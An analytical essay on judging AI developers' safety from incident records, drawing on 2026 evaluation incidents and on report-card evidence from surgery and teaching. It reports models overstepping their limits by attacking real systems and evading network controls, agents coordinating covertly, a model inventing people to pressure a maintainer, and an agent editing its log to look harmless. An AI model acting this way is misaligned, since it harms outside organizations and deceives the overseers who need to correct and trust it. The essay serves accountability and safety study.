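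These problems may not change the conclusion when the difference is large. Waymo's published injury rate is less than a fifth of the human rate, so it would still be lower if the benchmark were off by 30% or 50%. In the earlier case-mix example, Developer A was only 26% safer than Developer B, so an error as large as the 37% advantage that Autopilot got from its roads would be enough to reverse the ranking.

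## What do the incidents of 2026 say about frontier developers' practices?

The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 happened during tests of how well models can hack. To measure the models' full abilities, the testers had reduced or switched off the filters that customers' versions have. Some of the models then went beyond the exercise and attacked real organizations or tried to deceive real people.

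| | Anthropic's four incidents | The UK test | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | Anthropic, in a partner's environments | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | OpenAI |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Restricted, but the models got around the controls |
| Extent | 7 test runs | 10 of 122 test runs | About 700 agents |
| First to report it | Anthropic | AISI | Hugging Face |

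Such tests are much more hazardous than ordinary use. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The incidents are therefore better evidence about how developers build models and run dangerous tests than about the safety of a customer's chatbot.

### Was the setup or the model at fault?

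One partner, the testing company Irregular, built the environments where all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred. In each exercise, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open.

Anthropic's explanation changed over the next six weeks. On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. It reportedly told Congress something similar. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company who works on AI safety, says Anthropic wrote in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from this claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the criticism and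 a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming both a failure of operational security and two alignment faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September it withdrew the July interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

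The change came from new experiments in which Anthropic reran the models from chosen points in the incidents and altered the evidence they saw. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious code in a public software library while describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

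The reruns also weakened the most reassuring part of the July account, in which an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognized that the target was real. Anthropic had drawn some optimism from this, but the same model kept attacking in most of the reruns. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, calls it "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. The reruns support his claim, at least for the run in which the model stopped.

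The setup still contributed to the incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the fictional target had the same name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened in sealed environments.

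Both explanations can be right, because the two causes multiply:

$$\text{expected incidents} = E \times p \times q$$

Here $p$ is the share of test runs in which the model can reach real systems, and $q$ is the chance that it then attacks one. As an invented example, suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests, 0.1% of them have open internet access by mistake, and the model attacks a real system in 20% of those. The developer should expect 20 incidents. Sealing every environment would prevent all 20, and so would using a model that never attacks real systems. It therefore makes no sense to assign each cause a percentage of the blame.

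Anthropic's own practices affect both numbers, and failures in those practices raised $p$. It had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. A company-wide security effort that began in April had not covered outside evaluations.

Anthropic's training may have raised $q$. By spring 2026, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and some of them rewarded cheating. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for various problems, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings. To test the effect of flawed tasks, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave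 as much. This makes a link between training and the incidents plausible, though Anthropic found no single root cause of the biased reasoning.

Admissions like these measure practice directly, and Raudenbush and Willms had no such measurements for their Scottish schools. We can learn more about Anthropic's safety work from them than from the count of four incidents. But they don't show whether Anthropic is better or worse than average, because few other developers have described their training and testing failures in such detail.

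### What the UK test adds

AISI gave the models internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools. That makes $p$ equal to 1, and the results measure $q$ directly. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
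| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

These runs offer a rare comparison of two developers' models in the same setting, but they weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single line of activity by one agent. If the runs had been independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Because they weren't, the evidence against Mythos 5 is weaker than nine separate runs would provide.

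The task also pushed the models toward misbehaviour. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the exercise to succeed. If Mythos 5 had more runs with faulty prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison was unfair. But faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

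AISI later repeated the scenario in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This is strong evidence that the model's disposition contributed. The paper found similar results in other companies' models, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The part of the problem that all developers' models share belongs to the hazard $h$, and only Mythos 5's excess over that counts against Anthropic's $\theta$.

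More specifically, it counts against the part of $\theta$ that comes from the model. AISI had switched off both companies' filters against hacking, so the test did not measure how well those filters work. Anthropic estimates that the filters on a similar public model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence in the four earlier incidents, but in the UK test an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. A few incidents from one kind of test can therefore make a model's behaviour seem milder than it is.

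Anthropic's newer models look better so far. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If real tests showed the same drop and containment did not change, incidents would fall by more than 60%. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested.

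More outside testing could help settle this, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not submit its latest model to AISI before release. Whatever the reason, skipping tests lowers $E$ and shortens the record without making the model safer.

### What went wrong at OpenAI

OpenAI's incident was larger. In July 2026, the company was testing several models on hacking tasks when agents that should have worked separately began exchanging messages. They got around the controls on their internet access and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An internal research model did most of this.

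METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Before the investigation, people had believed only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

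The tasks themselves were an important cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93 / 198}{0.07 / 700} \approx 47$$

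Chatbot usage studies contain no comparable figure. The figure measures discussion rather than attacks, but it suggests that impossible tasks greatly increase the hazard. The other incidents fit this pattern. Two of Anthropic's models began looking for outside targets after failing to reach their simulated ones, and some of AISI's agents wrongly believed that no legitimate solution existed.

How OpenAI ran the tests was a matter of practice by the earlier definition, because OpenAI or another developer could have set aside tasks that no model had ever solved, or given agents a way to stop. The impossible tasks themselves look like a circumstance, since METR notes that their designers did not intend them to be impossible and that it can be hard to tell which tasks are possible.

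OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and gaining forbidden internet access. The people who led the response to an outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and the hacking tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI alert led the company to investigate. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that unauthorized communication and attempts to probe its systems had become more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. Better monitoring might have caught this in time, although OpenAI searched with the benefit of hindsight.

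Josh Hawley, chair of a Senate subcommittee examining the incident, has accused OpenAI of being "reckless" in continuing to test. He also complained that the company had "redacted many important details", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. The missed warnings partly support the charge of recklessness. As for the redactions, METR says it disclosed every one that mattered to its own conclusions, but OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine. METR's remit did not cover the breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the earlier incidents in training, so the figure of 700 agents does not include everything that went wrong that summer.

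### Four incidents, or seven, or seven hundred?

Whether Anthropic or OpenAI has the worse record depends on what one counts. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in its own tests, while OpenAI's incident, the Hugging Face attack, can count as one, so Anthropic looks four times as bad by number of incidents. OpenAI looks about a hundred times as bad if one counts the test runs or agents involved, because its incident involved about 700 agents and Anthropic's involved seven test runs.

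Neither comparison is good evidence about $\theta$. If two equally safe companies had the same exposure, hazard and recording share, five independent incidents would still split at least as unevenly as four to one about 38% of the time. The 700 agents provide far less information than 700 independent agents would, because they shared a message board and recruited each other. A simple count also leaves out severity, and OpenAI's incident was clearly more severe.

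A developer's safety record also depends on how many tests it runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every developer's models attack a real system in one of every 50,000 hacking tests. A developer that runs 150,000 tests a year would have a 95% chance of at least one incident that year, and one that runs 5,000 would have a 10% chance.

A total can also sound large only because the developer ran many tests. If OpenAI launched between 20,000 and 90,000 agents, the 700 were about 1% to 4% of them. That small share was still enough to break into another company. A developer that plans to run millions of agents can't treat a 1% failure rate as reassuring.

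Irregular, the partner that Anthropic used, may have contributed to other companies' incidents. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later mentioned other incidents involving AISI and Irregular, which OpenAI described as separate from the Hugging Face attack. To check whether Irregular was a common cause, an analyst would need to know how many tests each developer ran with Irregular and how many it ran elsewhere.

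### What does silence from other developers mean?

Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta has had such incidents with its own agents, according to PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026). OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) also names Meta, but it adds little independent evidence because it is an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

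METR's risk assessment in early 2026 covered Google and Meta as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, so a company without a famous incident may still have had some. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer took part, so the assessment provides no evidence about their records.

How much a developer's silence means depends on how likely it would be to find and disclose an incident. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer had a serious incident last year, and the developer discloses nothing. (These numbers are invented too.) If it would have disclosed an incident 80% of the time, the chance that it had one falls to

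$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

If the developer would have disclosed an incident only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%. A lack of reported incidents is therefore fairly reassuring when a developer publishes its searches, but is almost no evidence when the developer is secretive.

A developer may also have innocent reasons for reporting no incidents. It may run few hacking tests, or its models may be too weak to break into anything. If its models are open-weight, other people run them on their own computers, so an incident may never appear in any log that the developer can read.

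### Low risk because the models were limited

Anthropic has published a case that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. METR agreed in October 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing from the review. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

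A model's limits are mostly a result of circumstance rather than of the developer's practices. Anthropic therefore deserves credit only for the part of the low risk that comes from its safeguards and training, and METR relied less on that part than on the model's limits.

The low risk may also not last. In simplified form,

$$\text{risk of catastrophe} = \text{chance the model tries} \times \text{chance it succeeds}$$

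Suppose a model has a 1% chance of seriously trying to cause a catastrophe and a 1% chance of succeeding if it tries. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 in 10,000. If a stronger model is just as likely to try but has a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 200, with no change in the company's practices. To keep the risk where it was, the company would have to make the stronger model fifty times less likely to try, or find safeguards that stop 98% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

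Anthropic's argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) has the same weak point. The report's first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Its stated limitations include that the models might be stronger than Anthropic believes and that their capabilities might change suddenly as they grow.

This margin appears to be shrinking. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk of AI speeding up AI research, this time with extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for such risks. If so, a clean record from weaker models would be poor evidence about their successors, for the reason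 Littlewood and Strigini gave about new software.

### The best grade and several incidents

For the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, seven experts assessed nine companies' practices on 37 indicators. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports these grades:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C |
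| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | F |

The two companies with the best-documented hacking incidents of 2026 are also among the three with the highest grades in the Index. This is partly because the Index came out in early July, before either company had disclosed its incidents. But grades and incident counts could easily diverge again, because they measure different things.

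Openness may both improve a company's grade and lengthen its list of incidents, because it raises the recording share $r$. Anthropic led in five of the Index's six areas, which included transparency. The leading companies also build more capable models and probably run more dangerous tests, which raises $h$ and $E$.

Grades can also leave out the practice that fails. A company may have an excellent written safety policy and still not check whether a contractor has closed off a test environment. Bad practice also sometimes causes no recorded incident. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists lapses from Anthropic's own report, such as a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. That is evidence of poor practice even if nobody was harmed, but a count of break-ins would not include it.

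Circumstances can also affect grades. The top four companies are all American and keep their models closed. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, declined to guess whether the top three did well because they are American or because they are the richest and have been doing this the longest. If money buys safety staff and well-written policies, part of a high grade reflects a company's budget, although choosing to spend that money on safety is still one of the company's own practices.

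Some harms may fall outside both measures. The Index's panel criticized Anthropic over its military work, including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 girls. Amodei has said he doesn't know how the military used the system. If the link is real, the strike was far more severe than all the test incidents together, and no search of test transcripts would have found it.

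It will be hard to learn whether better grades go with fewer incidents. With only nine companies, the correlation between grades and incident rates would have to be about 0.67 or stronger to be statistically significant, and nobody has comparable rates for all nine. For now, the grades are better for judging what companies say and do about safety, and the incidents for finding where those efforts have failed.

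### What is known about each developer

An analyst would need all three divisors in the formula to turn these records into estimates of $\theta$. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can verify, so the existing figures are hard to compare.

The table below covers only unauthorized actions by models during tests. "Partly known" means there is some relevant evidence, but too little to calculate a rate to compare between companies. The hazard is never fully known, because nobody has measured how often an average developer's models would misbehave in the same tests.

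| Developer | Exposure, $E$ | Hazard, $h$ | Recording share, $r$ | Developer effect, $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly known: it published the number of transcripts it searched | Partly known: open internet access, filters off, blocked tasks | Partly known: a later search found one missed incident | Unknown overall; Mythos 5 did worse than other models in the UK test |
| OpenAI | Partly known: tens of thousands of agents in one set of tests | Partly known: unsolved tasks were much riskier | Partly known: the known extent grew after the first disclosure | Unknown overall; GPT-5.6 Sol had one bad run in 35 in the UK test |
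| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, though it took part in METR's assessment | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, though it took part in METR's assessment | Unknown |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chinese developers | Unknown, and outsiders also run their open-weight models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown overall; some models resisted misuse poorly in US government tests |

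## What happens once rewards depend on the record?

Surgeons, teachers and AI developers all have some control over their own records. They have little reason to use it until something valuable depends on the record, such as a contract, a fine or an insurance premium. (Insurers are already interested, and Trout and colleagues made their incident and usage indices for them.)

Developer A from the first worked example expects to record 12 incidents a year, which is 40 × 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.6. Suppose a large customer offers A a bonus if it records no more than six. A could get there in three ways:

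- It could work more carefully and halve θ. True incidents would fall from 20 to 10.
- It could turn away risky customers and halve the hazard $h$. A's own incidents would again fall to 10, but some of the others might happen at another company.
- It could search fewer logs and halve the recording share $r$. There would still be 20 incidents.

The customer sees six incidents in each case. Searching fewer logs is probably the cheapest of the three.

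### Surgeons who operated on healthier patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It added rates for named surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons that November. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare how treatment changed in these two states and in the rest of the country.

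The researchers followed bypass patients and heart-attack patients. Surgeons can choose who gets a bypass but have no control over who has a heart attack. If the report cards made surgeons avoid sicker patients, the bypass patients should have become healthier while the heart-attack patients did not. The researchers measured earlier illness by what hospitals had spent on each patient in the previous year.

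| Change in earlier hospital spending per patient, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% |
| All heart-attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |

After the report cards began, healthier heart-attack patients received more bypasses, while sicker patients did not and had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery with a balloon. The sicker patients' readmissions rose by about 2.3 percentage points for heart failure, from a base of 9.4%, and by about 0.5 points for another heart attack. It is less clear whether more of them died, because their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other.

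The share of bypass patients who died within a year fell by about one percentage point, so the policy looked successful if only those patients were counted. Earlier studies had found a similar drop and credited better surgery. Dranove and colleagues attribute it to bypass patients being healthier, since deaths among heart-attack patients as a whole did not fall.

The adjustment for illness didn't prevent this, because a surgeon examining a patient can see signs of risk that no database records. A surgeon with few patients may also fear that two or three unlucky deaths will ruin their reputation, even if the adjustment is right on average. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

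One clear benefit of the report cards was that teaching hospitals took on more of the sickest heart-attack patients, who probably had the most to gain from good care. The study covers at most the first four years, so it would have missed slower improvements.

Later studies disagree about how much surgeons avoided sick patients. Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do healthcare report cards cause providers to select patients and raise quality*, examined the early 1990s in Pennsylvania, when hospitals and surgeons knew that scores were coming but patients couldn't yet see them. The report cards lowered the death rate of bypass patients by only 0.05 percentage points. Better surgery and healthier patients would both have lowered it, so Chen and Meinecke concluded that neither had happened. But Dranove and colleagues assume that Pennsylvania's report cards had no effect until 1993, so both studies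 may be right about different years.

Results can also improve because patients change surgeons. Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues found that Pennsylvania's poorly rated and unrated surgeons lost patients, while highly rated surgeons' patient numbers did not change significantly.

The evidence on angioplasty points more clearly to avoidance. NEJM Clinician describes a study of Medicare patients who had heart attacks in 2010. In three states that published results, 37.7% had an angioplasty, compared with 42.7% in seven nearby states that didn't. Journal Watch's *PCI Utilization Lower in States with Public Reporting of Outcomes* (2012) reports that the gap was widest for the highest-risk patients, but overall death rates were the same. Either the missing procedures would have saved few lives, or better care elsewhere made up for them.

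*The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* reviewed 27 studies and found positive results in 14. That is encouraging, but when a study follows only treated patients, avoiding high-risk patients can look like better care, as the bypass figures show.

### Teachers who improved or left

Washington, D.C. got more of the response it wanted. Its teacher evaluation system, IMPACT, began in 2009 and gave each teacher a score from 100 to 400. Teachers who scored below 175 lost their jobs immediately, and those who scored from 175 to 249 had a year to improve. The best teachers could earn a bonus of up to $25,000.

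*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) compares teachers who scored just below 250 with those who scored just above it. The two groups were nearly identical, but only the lower-scoring group faced dismissal. The threat raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations of teacher performance.

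The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a US government reviewer of education research, did not accept these results because the paper lacked the information needed to check that the groups were comparable. *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (Dee, James and Wyckoff, 2019) found similar effects for 2012 to 2016, after the district had changed the system. This similarity makes the original findings more credible.

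Visiting evaluators from outside the school did about two in five classroom observations, and their ratings rose about as much as the principals' did. This suggests that the increase did not come from principals inflating the scores of teachers they wanted to keep. Security firms that checked the district's tests for cheating found serious violations in at most a dozen classrooms a year.

The same district had more trouble with figures that schools recorded themselves. Dee and colleagues describe school leaders who manipulated attendance and course-credit data to meet targets, and schools that let students graduate without meeting the requirements. None of these figures counted toward teachers' IMPACT scores. The contrast suggests that outside observers make a measure harder to manipulate.

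IMPACT is also weaker evidence for value-added scores than it appears. About 83% of the general teachers had no such score, and classroom observation made up three-quarters of those teachers' ratings. Rewards for test results alone have done worse. Dee and Wyckoff cite an experiment in Nashville that offered mathematics teachers up to $15,000 and had no detectable effect on their pupils' results.

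Houston's school district used value-added scores when deciding whether to dismiss teachers. A private company calculated the scores with secret software, and teachers could not check them. Their union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed a trial on whether using these scores violated the teachers' right to due process. The two sides settled that year without a court ruling on whether the scores were accurate, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

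The case also showed a problem with relative measures. The district had acknowledged that correcting one teacher's data could change every other teacher's score. Correcting one developer's data could likewise change every other developer's θ, so a developer would need to see its competitors' data to check its own estimate.

The American Statistical Association warned in 2014 that evidence for value-added models came from districts where little depended on the scores. A model that predicts well under those conditions may predict badly once schools use it for pay or dismissal. Teachers might spend more time on test preparation, stop helping colleagues, or avoid schools where good scores are hard to get.

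That caution applies to the reassuring estimates of forecast bias from Los Angeles and New York. A bias of 3% in a year when nobody was trying to influence the scores may not stay at 3% once bonuses depend on them.

### What AI developers could do

Nobody appears to have measured these responses among AI developers, but the opportunities are easy to find.

A careful developer may have reason to refuse risky customers, even if an insurer adjusts for risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital chain would bring Developer A one million sessions with a true hazard of 6 incidents per million, but the insurer's model predicts only 2. A's θ is 0.5, so it should expect 3 incidents where an average developer would have 6. The insurer would compare those 3 incidents with the 2 it predicted and conclude that A was 50% worse than average. A would protect its record by refusing the hospitals,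 which might then go to a less careful supplier.

If hospitals used good public records to find careful developers, the records could also have the opposite effect and send riskier work to those developers, just as the sickest heart patients ended up at teaching hospitals.

A developer could make its record look better without turning anyone away by paying another firm to run its most dangerous tests and leaving that firm's incidents out of its own total. Even an honest company has to decide which outside incidents to count. Anthropic's total of four, for example, leaves out the UK AI Security Institute's incident.

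Companies in other industries have used vague definitions to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that told regulators their defects had nothing to do with safety, including one that later recalled cars for the same defects. Some American states didn't require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. An AI developer could similarly call a break-in a "test artefact" or count only events that caused financial loss.

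Outsiders have a harder time noticing when a developer searches fewer of its logs. Wei and Heim warn that firms may deliberately keep fewer documents if they fear lawsuits. If Anthropic had faced a large automatic fine for each break-in it found in its old tests, its lawyers might well have advised it not to search them.

Reporting duties can still improve safety. Wei and Heim cite a finding that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumers filed those complaints, so the companies couldn't have caused the drop by recording less.

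### What the law requires developers to report

By November 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. New York followed in December. The main American and European rules cover only the developers of the most advanced models:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
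|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who gets the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state, with a new oversight office in its financial regulator | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
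| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 | Yearly reports from the new office | No routine publication of incident reports |

Lawmakers had agreed on these terms by the end of 2025, and later amendments may have changed some details. The EU's code is voluntary, but following it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act.

The thresholds are high. California's "critical safety incidents" include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so many probably wouldn't qualify. The EU code fits them better because it has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches.

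The reports would reveal little of what an analyst needs to estimate θ. None of the three laws makes developers publish a count of sessions or test runs alongside their incidents, so $E$ would remain unknown. The reports contain some information about $h$. For example, a developer in California must state whether an incident involved its own internal use of a model, and reports under the EU code cover the causes. But the reports describe only incidents, and estimating a hazard also requires data on similar occasions when nothing went wrong.

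Members of the public can report incidents too, so California officials could get a rough estimate of $r$ by checking how many of those incidents the developer had also reported. The estimate would probably be too high, since outsiders mostly notice conspicuous incidents. Only officials could make this comparison, because the yearly summaries don't identify companies.

### Remedies and their costs

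Auditing how well developers detect incidents should probably come first, because without it almost any reward for a short record also rewards not looking. An outside auditor could plant staged incidents in a developer's logs. If Developer A caught 120 of 200, its recording share would be about 60%, with a 7-point margin of error. An analyst would divide A's 12 recorded incidents by 0.6 to estimate that 20 occurred. If A halved its searching, it would record 6 incidents and the next audit would find a share of about 30%, so the estimate would still be 20 and A would gain nothing by looking less.

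The audit has drawbacks. The auditor needs access to logs that may contain users' private conversations, and someone has to keep inventing realistic incidents before developers learn to recognise the old ones. The audit also can't detect incidents for which the developer kept no logs.

Giving credit for disclosure addresses a different problem, that a developer may find an incident and say nothing. Suppose an outsider has a 10% chance of discovering an incident, and the fine for hiding it is $1 million. Silence then has an expected cost of $100,000. If disclosure would cost more than that in fines and lost contracts, a company that cares only about money will stay silent. The chance of discovery may be low in practice, since Anthropic's cases showed that even the victims of a break-in may not notice it.

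A regulator could therefore reduce penalties for incidents that developers report themselves. But a company could then get leniency for a serious failure by confessing early, or submit hundreds of trivial reports to look open. The first problem would be smaller if the regulator reduced only the fine and still required the company to compensate victims and fix the fault.

Aviation goes further and protects people who report near misses. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects the reports, removes the names, and has received more than two million since 1975. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use them to punish anyone. American railways copied the system, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join such a system, because they compete fiercely and already withhold technical details.

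Protection also makes the reports useless for comparing companies. Every developer can learn about a dangerous test setup from an anonymous database, but nobody can use it to estimate a particular developer's θ. Wei and Heim conclude that learning and accountability often need separate systems. An AI regulator could require named reports of serious harm and let a body like NASA collect the near misses.

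Common exposure figures would be easier to produce. Developers already count sessions for billing, so the main obstacles are agreeing on units and companies' wish to keep their sales secret. A developer could easily inflate a single total. If A added 40 million automated one-line requests that almost never cause harm, its incident rate would halve. Separate totals for chat, coding agents and dangerous tests would prevent most of this inflation and also help an analyst estimate $h$.

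Some health authorities have instead removed the hardest cases from the record. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors became less reluctant to treat very sick patients after some places stopped counting heart attacks with cardiogenic shock. An AI regulator could similarly exclude emergency medical uses, so that the record gave developers no reason to refuse them. But the public record would then omit the uses in which mistakes may be most dangerous.

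Judging practices directly avoids many of these problems, because an inspector can check whether a test environment is sealed without waiting for a model to escape from it. It also rewards developers for something they control, which Dee and Wyckoff suggest may be one reason IMPACT worked better than bonuses for test scores. But inspections are expensive. IMPACT typically required five observations of each teacher a year, and a frontier developer is far more complicated than a classroom. Inspectors may reward good paperwork or demand precautions that don't reduce incidents. Washington announced only the first of its five observations in advance, and AI inspectors could arrive unannounced too and choose for themselves which test environments to examine.
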